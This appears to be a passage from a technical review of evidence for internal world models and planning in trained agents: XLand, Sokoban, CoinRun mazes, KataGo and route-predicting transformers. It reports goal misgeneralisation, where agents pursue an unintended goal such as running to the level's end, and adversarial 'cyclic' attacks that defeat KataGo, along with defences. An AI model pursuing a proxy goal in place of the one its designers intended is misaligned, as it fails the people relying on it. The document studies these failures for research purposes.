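Fine-tuning gives some idea of how much room for improvement there was. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the agent earned 39% of the maximum conceivable reward, while copies fine-tuned for 30 minutes on each task earned 77%. Part of this gap was probably unavoidable, since the copies could learn the layout of each world in advance.

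The 10th percentile doesn't measure the worst case, since about 1,170 of the 11,746 test tasks could have had a score of zero without changing it. The agent scored above zero on every task that was possible, but its score on some of them may have been very low. On a broader set of goals that includes the hand-written tasks, the 2021 agent's worst-case regret was 1, because it never led the co-player to the target floor, although its fine-tuned copy could.

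The human results show that AdA's true regret on "Spacer tool" was close to 1, but comparing AdA only with its fine-tuned copy would suggest no regret, because the copy also failed.

### A world model that changes during an episode

The theorems assume a single transition function, but in XLand 2.0 the same action can have different effects in different tasks. A world model for AdA would therefore need two parts. The first is knowledge that applies to every task, such as how objects fall and that some combinations are dead ends, which the agent can store in its weights. The second is an estimate of the current task's rules, which the agent has to infer during the episode and keep in memory. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also favours defining a world model broadly, as knowledge that is useful across many environments and tasks.

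The two parts combine as follows, where r stands for a possible set of rules:

P(next state | history, action) = sum over r of P(r | history) × P(next state | state, action, r).

The agent predicts what would happen under each possible set of rules and weights each prediction by how likely those rules are, given what it has seen so far.

Another hand-written task, "3 spheres jumbled", is a simple example. Only one of three spheres creates the goal object when picked up, and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per trial. Each sphere initially has a 1/3 probability of being the right one. If the first sphere fails, each of the others has a probability of 1/2, and if the second fails too, the third is certain. An ideal agent would therefore succeed with probability 1/3 in the first trial, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third.

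This agent has no regret at any stage, although comparing it with a fine-tuned copy that always succeeds would give it an apparent regret of 0.67 in the first trial. Nayebi's threshold bets, which compare an outcome with a lottery, could recover the agent's model. After one failure, the agent should prefer either remaining sphere to any lottery with less than a 50% chance of winning.

AdA improves over repeated trials, as an agent that infers rules would, but there is a simpler explanation. Each trial starts from the same state, apart from the direction the agent faces, so an agent could improve by repeating a successful route without learning why it worked. The random object positions in XLand-MiniGrid make this much harder. The shortcuts in *From Memories to Maps* are also difficult to explain as repetition, although an agent might find some of them just by heading toward the reward.

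Bauer and colleagues also let the fine-tuned copy control the first trial, so that AdA could learn from a demonstration. When the solution involved one or two rules, AdA usually triggered the right ones immediately afterwards. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. This suggests a limit on how much AdA can learn from one trial, but we can't tell from it whether AdA had stored rules or actions.

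AdA also did equally well in the first trial whether it had one trial or eight. If it were planning ahead with a model of its own uncertainty, one might expect it to sacrifice some reward in the first of eight trials to learn more. Bauer and colleagues point out that the sacrifice might not be worthwhile in XLand, or their training may have discouraged it.

### What researchers found inside

Stooke and colleagues examined the 2021 agent's activations using 30,000 episodes. They clustered similar activation patterns with an unsupervised method, then checked whether the clusters separated states with a certain property from states without it. They counted a property as represented if this classification had a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, where 50% is chance.

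By this standard, the network represented whether it was early in the episode, whether the agent was holding an object and whether its goal currently held. The last result is the most interesting because the agent doesn't see its reward and has to work out from images whether it has succeeded. But the researchers also trained the network to predict which of the relations in its goal were true, so they had partly built this ability in. They did not find a representation of all the relations in the goal, including those in options that the agent wasn't pursuing.

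These properties all concern the present state, the time or the goal rather than what would happen if the agent took a particular action, so the analysis did not test for a world model in the theorems' sense. The negative result is also weak evidence, since a network can represent a property in a way that this kind of clustering misses. Without interventions, the researchers could not tell whether the agent was using the information.

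AdA contains a predictive model only because Bauer and colleagues built one into the network. It predicts rewards, values and the agent's own actions up to four steps ahead, or about half a second. It doesn't have to predict the next state, so it resembles the value-equivalent models in the previous section more than a full world model. Bauer and colleagues analysed AdA's behaviour in detail but did not probe its activations for representations of a task's rules.

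### An experiment on a single agent

XLand-MiniGrid would be a good setting for testing the competence premise and the structural prediction together, because the experimenter knows all the rules. The experiment could work as follows:

1. **Set up the environment.** Show the agent the whole grid but hide the rules, and give it 25 trials of each task.
2. **Train on ordinary goals.** Extend the goal language to include sequences and "or". Train the agent on goals such as "make a red circle and then stand next to it, or pick up the green square". Leave out all goals that set an outcome against its opposite.
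3. **Measure ordinary competence.** Test the agent on held-out tasks with generous time limits, and count only trials that begin after it has seen every rule it needs. The best achievable chance of success is then 1, so regret is simply the failure rate. Report separately how often the agent discovers all the rules.
4. **Offer diagnostic goals.** After the agent has seen a rule take effect, save the episode. In a copy, offer an either-or goal like the one about A and B above, and record which way the agent turns. Repeat with left and right swapped, so that an agent that always turns left is right only half the time. Then run the chosen branch to the end to check that the agent can complete it.
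5. **Probe the activations.** Train a simple probe to read what a rule produces, and test it on combinations of objects that were not in the probe's training data. Its accuracy should rise once the agent has seen the rule take effect.
6. **Intervene.** Take two episodes that are identical except for what one rule produces. Copy activations from one into the other, and check whether the agent now turns the other way. As a control, copy activations from an episode with the same rule but a different layout, which should not change the agent's choice.

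Running all the tests at many points during training, and on an untrained network, would show whether the recovered rules become more accurate as ordinary competence improves. If the agent did well on ordinary goals but no better than chance on the diagnostic ones, the kind of broad competence that XLand scores measure would not be enough for the theorem to apply. If it did well on both, the rules would have to be recoverable from its choices. The probe and the intervention would then be the informative tests, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that either will succeed.

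Deterministic rules test whether the agent knows what will happen, but not whether it knows how likely an outcome is. A second version could make each rule work only some of the time. It would then be fair to compare the agent's estimate with the best estimate possible from the same episode rather than with the true probability, because even the best estimate would typically be off by about 0.16 after ten observations of a rule that works half the time.

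Another useful test would also train an agent on tasks that all share one set of rules. That agent could store the rules in its weights and do just as well on its own tasks. If the experimenter then changed a rule without warning, this agent would probably keep turning the wrong way, while an agent that infers rules during the episode should switch soon after seeing the new result.

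## Sokoban agents and evidence of internal planning

Researchers learned little about the internals of the XLand agents, which faced an enormous range of tasks. They have learned much more about the internals of agents trained on Sokoban, a single puzzle game in which the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Researchers often use the game to study planning because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the mistake becomes obvious.

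### An agent without a built-in model

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Sokoban without giving them a model of the game or a search procedure. Training rewarded the agents for solving levels and never required them to predict the next state. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board. The version that later researchers studied has three layers, each with 32 *channels*, or sheets of numbers covering the whole board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. The network's computation at each square depends mostly on the neighboring squares.

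The levels have four boxes on a 10×10 board with walls around the edge. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of unseen levels. A larger feedforward network solved 96%, and an agent that simulated moves with a built-in learned model solved 84%. Memorisation can't explain the result, because a DRC trained on only 10,000 levels did just 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels.

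Guez and colleagues also made a medium set from levels that a weaker agent had failed ten times in a row, and a hard set by the same method with a stronger agent. Their best agents solved 95% of the medium levels and 80% of the hard ones. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC only on ordinary levels. It solved 99.3% of unseen ordinary levels and 76.6% of medium ones. Sokoban is deterministic, so on solvable levels the agent's average regret is its failure rate, which is 0.007 on ordinary levels and 0.234 on medium ones. Its worst-case regret is 1 because it fails some levels.

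Extra computation before the first move helps agents solve more levels. When Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the agents solved about 5 percentage points more of the medium levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve. In the 2024 replication, six extra steps raised the solve rate by 4.7 points, with 6.9% of levels going from failed to solved and 2.2% from solved to failed. On the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it had otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

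The agent also often walks in a small circle at the start of a level, although every move reduces its reward. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles, so most of them probably serve to give it more time to compute.

### Reading future moves from the activations

An agent could benefit from extra time without having a plan, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC that they had trained themselves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Neither direction is visible on the board, because both depend on what the agent does later. Together, the directions for all the squares describe a route for the agent and a route for each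 box.

The probes had only 160 parameters and used the activations for one square at a time. They did far better than similar probes that used the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input greatly improved the probes that used the board but hardly changed those that used the activations. The network therefore seems to use the activations for each square to store what will happen there.

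However, the baseline is weak because the probe is given only one square of the board, which holds a wall, a box or a target. Beating it shows that the network combines information from different parts of the board, but the network could do this using heuristics without planning.

Predictions far into the future are harder to explain that way. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on the hard levels. The probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 86%, and the probe for the agent's own moves had a score of 72%. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual moves that the probe finds. The box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

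A high score means that the activations predict what the agent will do, so an agent that followed bad plans would also score well. A feedforward network that solved only 59% of medium levels had a box-push score of 84.5%, although that score was measured on easier levels than those used for the DRC.

### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 episodes. The probes' predictions improved over the ticks, so the network was still working out its later moves while the board stayed the same. In many levels, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first marked a short route that would have pushed a box into a corridor and blocked the agent's way. A few ticks later, it had replaced that route with a longer one that avoided the problem.

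This looks like an agent checking a plan and rejecting it, but the evidence comes from examples that the researchers built and selected. They also compared versions of the agent saved during training and found that those whose plans were easier to read gained more from extra computation. That fits the planning explanation, but many abilities improve together during training.

### Changing the plan

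Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses these plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at the squares of the short route. They also marked the first step of the long route, but left the rest of the route to the network. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

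| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box result in the third layer is the most convincing. For the agent's route, the success rate with random directions had a standard deviation of more than 30 points across five sets, so some random changes must have worked quite often. The 200 levels of each type were also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

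In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on the hard levels. It changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases, but the agent's direction in only 7%. They also report a "best-case" figure of 82.5% for boxes, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. That adds little, because three independent attempts with a 49% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The network seemed to resist interventions that would obviously get a box stuck, and it usually returned to a better plan once the intervention stopped.

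### Part of a transition model

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 mark future movements. For example, a strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 11%, compared with 41% for 37 randomly chosen movement channels.

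The plan is built up as follows:

1. The boxes, the agent and the targets activate the squares next to them.
2. The network's weights extend each route by one square at a time. If a box moves right, it will be one square further right, and the weights pass the activation to exactly that square. Similar weights work backward from the targets, and weaker ones let a route turn.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
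4. Where routes for the same box conflict, they suppress each other until the stronger one remains.

The weights in step 2 encode where a pushed box ends up, and those in step 3 encode that walls stop it. Together they encode part of the transition function, even though the network never had to predict a next state. The researchers found similar weights in four more training runs. Their account doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, and they could not interpret 21 of the channels.

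Whether this process counts as search is less clear. In 2024, the team looked for a representation of how good each plan was and found none, so they concluded with low confidence that the network does not compare plans. The later work shows that routes do compete, but not on their length. In one test, the researchers planted two unfinished routes of 13 and 7 squares in the network's memory. When both were two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter. The agent usually finds short routes because they tend to connect first.

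### The circularity objection to interventions

Richens and colleagues object that interventions can presuppose the world model researchers are looking for. For example, researchers might erase a wall from a network's representation of the board and find that the agent then acts as it should on a board without that wall. An agent that responded sensibly to every such change would have low regret under interventions, and by the theorem of Richens and Everitt it would already need a causal model.

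Most of the Sokoban interventions avoid this problem because they change the plan rather than the represented world. For the same reason, they provide good evidence that the agent uses a plan but little evidence about whether it has a world model. An agent could follow a planted route without knowing anything about the effects of its moves.

One experiment in the 2025 study comes closer to what Richens and colleagues have in mind. The researchers turned the negative activations at walls positive, and on one level the network planned a route through the wall. They also tested the change on cases from 512 levels where a negative activation seemed to be erasing part of a route. Making the activation positive prevented the erasure in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but only 49% in those for imminent moves. The researchers measured the network's response instead of assuming it,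 and the intervention could have failed, as it often did for imminent moves. The pattern in the weights is also evidence of a partial transition model, and it doesn't depend on interventions.

It would be circular to count these responses as proof that the agent copes with changed environments and then cite them as confirmation that such agents have causal models. A more practical concern is that in 2024 the team chose the intervention strength with the largest effect, which makes a high success rate less surprising.

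### Planning where performance fails

The DRC's final module accepts only 10×10 boards. To test larger ones, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it in 2024 with a simple readout that agreed with the original on 78% of moves. On a public collection of levels, the modified agent solved 13% of those with both sides longer than 10, 19% of those with only one side longer, and 45% of those no larger than the training boards. Size was not the only difficulty, since the agent failed more than half of the levels in the last group. The readout probably caused some of the failures, so these results underestimate how well the network plans.

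A simpler test used winding corridors, which are long but easy to understand. The agent solved them up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, however much extra time it had. On a different large level, the researchers found in 2025 that the activations faded as routes grew, so a plan couldn't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve winding corridors up to 25×25, and a 40×40 version of a level that the original network could solve at 20×20 but not at 30×30. The network had learned a method that works on larger boards, but its signals were only strong enough for the boards it trained on. However, a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on the 40×40 level.

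Bush and colleagues also found planning outside the training conditions. Their network formed plans on boards with extra boxes, rerouted when new walls appeared, and planned box routes even on boards with no agent to carry them out. But sometimes the planning fails. In one Sokoban level, the agent in the 2024 study kept pushing two boxes in turn onto the same target. Researchers could separate failures of planning from failures to carry out a plan by checking how often the decoded plan would have solved a level that the agent failed.

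A chess network also performs useful internal computation that doesn't always determine its behaviour. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a network from the program Leela Chess Zero, using difficult puzzles with a single best line of play. The network represented later moves in the solution, and changing activations at the squares where those moves would land had unusually large effects on its output. The researchers did not test whether the network compares different lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it considers several, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the original tests on "forgotten" puzzles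 to see whether look-ahead had failed or was still operating, and argues that learned preferences override it. The original study selected positions likely to require look-ahead, so it doesn't show how much the network relies on look-ahead in ordinary play.

### Comparison with the predictions

The Sokoban agent doesn't meet a premise that requires competence at many goals, because its only kind of goal is to put every box on a target. Each arrangement of targets could count as a separate goal, but all of them would have a depth of one, where the error bound of Richens and colleagues is meaningless. Boxes can also get permanently stuck, which violates their assumption that every state is reachable from every other. We therefore can't use their theorem to predict anything about this agent.

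Researchers can read a plan directly from the Sokoban agent's activations, and changing that plan changes what the agent does. These findings go beyond the theorem, which would have guaranteed only that an observer could work out the transition function from the agent's choices. They are closer to the looser conjecture about agent-like internals, since the network has a partial model of how boxes move, a process that builds and selects routes, and channels that mark the targets. The 2025 study presents the network as an example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

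However, the same weights encode where a box will land and extend the plan to that square, so the world model and the planner are not separate parts. Critics of the conjecture suggested that planning and knowledge of the world could be interleaved in this way. Anyone looking for a separate world model in this network might have concluded that it had none.

The case also provides little evidence about how common such internals are. Researchers chose the DRC because it already behaved as if it planned, and its grid-shaped memory and local updates are well suited to extending routes square by square. Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in a feedforward Sokoban network, and preliminary evidence from a simplified Pac-Man game. A fairer test of the conjecture would select agents across many architectures for competence alone and count how many have internal plans.

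## CoinRun and Go agents that fail in unusual situations

The Sokoban agent fails mostly on levels that are larger or harder than its training levels, but other agents fail on tasks that look no harder than usual. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun do well until someone moves the coin. The Go program KataGo beats the best human players but loses to an opponent that amateurs can defeat.

### Moving the coin

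In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. The gap between its training and test scores shows how much the agent relies on memorised levels. With too few training levels, agents tend to learn sequences of moves that don't work on other levels.

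A small gap between training and test performance doesn't show which goal the agent has learned. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" require the same behaviour in training and testing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two goals by training agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then testing them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

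*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. The trained agent closed only about 8% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and it may have done so merely by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A small change to the training levels largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

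### One agent, two values of regret

If every coin in the replication was reachable, the best achievable chance of getting the coin was close to 1, and the agent's average regret for "get the coin" was about 0.41. Its regret for "reach the end" could be far lower, for example 0.05 if it reached the end of 95% of levels. The agent's behavior is the same in both calculations, so whether it counts as competent depends on the goal the tester assumes.

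The exact wording of the goal can matter too. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. An agent that always opened all the chests in the end would have no regret for "eventually open every chest", but it could have a high regret if the goal included a deadline. (This agent sometimes failed on both counts, because it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory.)

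### Choosing the goal afterwards

If testers can choose the goal after watching the agent, any agent can pass. A robot stuck in a corner has zero regret for the goal "stay in this corner", and for any deterministic policy, testers can write a goal that rewards exactly what the policy does. A competence premise that every agent satisfies can't imply that an agent has a world model.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem because its set of goals is fixed in advance and the agent receives each goal as an input. The CoinRun agent has no goal input, so a tester can't ask it to get the coin and then ask it to reach the end.

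Guessing a goal from behaviour can still be informative if the tester then checks the guess in new situations. Langosco and colleagues noticed that "reach the end" could mean either running right or running to the wall at the end of the level, so they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, which fits "run right". However, the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, which fits "run to the wall" instead.

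The researchers also propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were heading for one of a fixed list of goals with how probable it would be if the agent were a simple device that only reacts to the square in front of it. On a 20×20 grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability that paths leading to the goal's old position were goal-directed, compared with about 7% for mostly random paths. The fixed list prevents testers from inventing a goal to suit the behaviour. But the researchers designed the tested paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

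Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested inferred preferences on a larger scale. They trained over 100 agents in small mazes to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Using three quarters of the pairs, they fitted a score for each object and predicted which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, although training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects.

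This supports inferring a goal from some choices and testing it on others, but it doesn't measure regret. An agent that reaches its preferred object in 51% of mazes counts the same as one that reaches it in 99%.

### Inside a maze-solving agent

Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in mazes. Agents trained with cheese always in the top-right corner still went there when the cheese was somewhere else. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the internals of one of Langosco's agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5×5 squares nearest the corner.

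In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" fully describes its behaviour. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which affected the agent's choice even when the number of steps was the same. Straight-line distance would not affect an agent that compared only the lengths of routes, so this agent seems to go to the cheese partly because the cheese looks close.

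About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues found by eye 11 channels whose strongest activations follow the cheese. When they replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. Activations from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%.

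The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing a single activation out of 32,768. In mazes without cheese, setting that activation to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. The average probability per step of following the direct route to the target was 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The edits worked less well the further the target was from the agent's usual route to the corner. The researchers had also tuned the edit's strength by hand on one maze.

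The agent therefore represents where the cheese is and uses that information, although it often fails to get the cheese. High regret for "get the cheese" would be weak evidence that it lacks the information. But the cheese's location is a feature of the current state, so the 11 channels don't show that the network represents a transition function. They also don't show how it finds a route through the walls.

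### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. Search per move is measured in *visits*, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any human player.

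Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it:

1. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Training starts against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary wins often enough, the researchers switch to a stronger version or give KataGo more search.

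The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another, which discovered the *cyclic attack*. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically gives itself a more than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. These are the cyclic adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

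| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo defend against the adversary, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs at ordinary Go.

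We can estimate KataGo's regret against the adversary from the amateurs' results, even though nobody knows how to play Go optimally. If we treat the adversary as part of the environment, the best achievable chance of winning must be close to 1, because even amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo's regret is therefore about 0.97 at 4,096 visits and 0.72 at 10 million.

Humans can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without help from a computer. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Pelrine beat a top KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, normally a decisive advantage. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 4,096 visits. Other players have since beaten several more programs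 with the same attack.

Because the adversary had trained only against KataGo, it won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine's better results suggest that the programs share a general weakness rather than one losing sequence of moves.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary, which lost all 50 of its games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network, and the adversary won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits.

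In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. The first alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a *vision transformer*, which can combine information from distant parts of the board more directly. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, adds a result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits.

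| Defended version | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, with cyclic positions in training | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | The same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with more such positions | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
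| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and the separately trained attacker hardly ever won at 4,096 visits. But each defended version lost often to at least one new attack. The nine-round version could beat the attackers from earlier rounds but still failed against new variants of the cyclic attack that look only slightly different to a human. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger variety of attacks might work, but finding the attacks takes a lot of computation. In their nine rounds, it took 18 times as much as defending against them.

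It is unclear how vulnerable KataGo is now, because there seem to be no published tests of the attack on networks released after May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still mentions the attacks as evidence of flaws in superhuman programs. By August 2026, KataGo had released a stronger network based on transformers, according to AI Sensei, a company that uses KataGo to analyse players' games. The vision transformer's losses suggest that the new design may not solve the problem, although that network was weaker and hadn't trained on cyclic positions.

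### What goes wrong inside KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network's method of counting liberties fails on rings. KataGo's older networks are *convolutional*, meaning most of their computation passes information between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long chain of stones, such a network could add them up from point to point. On a ring, it could go all the way round and count the same liberties again, so the group would seem much safer than it is. In support of this, Wu reports that breaking the ring usually corrects KataGo's judgement, even when the group inside remains surrounded.

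The vision transformer also lost, which is evidence that convolutional networks alone aren't to blame. Tseng and colleagues think a likelier cause is that KataGo learns by playing against itself. Large rings are rare in such games, so the network has little chance to learn a counting method that handles them. A transformer trained the same way could have learned a similar shortcut.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. This suggests where the misjudgement arises, but confirming that those channels cause it would require altering them and checking whether the judgement changes.

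The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to recapture, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. One of the network's inputs marks such moves as illegal, yet Wu found that its predictions in these positions do not change with the version of the rule in force. This error does concern the transition function, since the network treats a forbidden move as available. The search procedure applies the rules exactly, which probably explains why the gift attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

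### Why these failures don't contradict the theorems

The theorems based on worst-case regret don't apply to either system. The CoinRun agent can't receive different goals, and its regret for the goal its designers intended is high. KataGo also has only one goal, to win, and its regret is close to 1 against some opponents, so mistakes in its network don't contradict the theorems.

KataGo's search also contains a perfect transition function for the board, because programmers gave it the rules of Go. It still loses because it can't search to the end of the game and relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. A correct model of the rules is therefore not enough for low regret, and the theorems don't imply that it is.

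Like the planners in the 20-state environments, KataGo seems to act consistently on its own estimates, even when they are wrong. If someone could adapt the recovery procedure to Go, we should expect it to reveal KataGo's false beliefs about rings.

### Rare failures and average regret

A premise about average regret might still hold for KataGo, because it almost never meets these positions in ordinary play. Wu estimates that the troublesome rings occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. Even if KataGo lost every one of those games when it could have won, its average regret would rise by at most 0.001. That average is a sensible measure of KataGo's quality for someone who uses it to review ordinary games.

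But Nayebi's theorem assumes low average regret on the diagnostic goals, and a record of ordinary games doesn't establish that. Even if a similar theorem held for ordinary games, KataGo's average error could be low while it was completely wrong about something as rare as the rings, just as the robot's could be low despite its mistake about the door. The average premise therefore gives no reason to expect KataGo to judge rings correctly.

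An average also applies only to the mix of situations over which it was calculated. If KataGo always failed in the bad positions, its average regret would be 1 against an opponent that could always force those positions.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a similar result for agents that learn the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and the wrong one require different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can lose at most 1 point on each of those levels, so its average training score is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the agent later meets only such levels, and loses more than 0.5 points on each by pursuing the wrong goal, its average regret (the best possible score minus its own) rises above 0.5. By contrast, an agent whose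 regret is at most 0.01 on every level has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of those levels.

In an experiment with three kinds of maze, agents trained on randomly generated levels learned the wrong goal unless enough of the levels distinguished it from the intended one. The share needed was about 10% in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. Methods that concentrate on high-regret levels, where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, usually needed fewer. The best of them worked in all three mazes when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best achievable score. When the same method used an estimate based on the best score seen so far, it did worse than ordinary training in a maze with keys and chests. Agents there rarely got high scores on the distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimate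 was unreliable on those levels.

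## Sequence models of taxi routes and Othello

Most of the agents discussed so far learned from rewards. A *sequence model* learns only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a taxi's next turn or the next move in a game, but its predictions can be used as actions. A model that predicts the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far is a goal-conditioned policy for any taxi that follows its predictions.

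### Three models of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on routes through Manhattan. The models never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker.

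The researchers trained separate models on three kinds of route: 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million shortest paths with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks. On new pairs of starting points and destinations, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, so the average regret on these trips was between 0.01 and 0.04. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

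### Merging and separating routes

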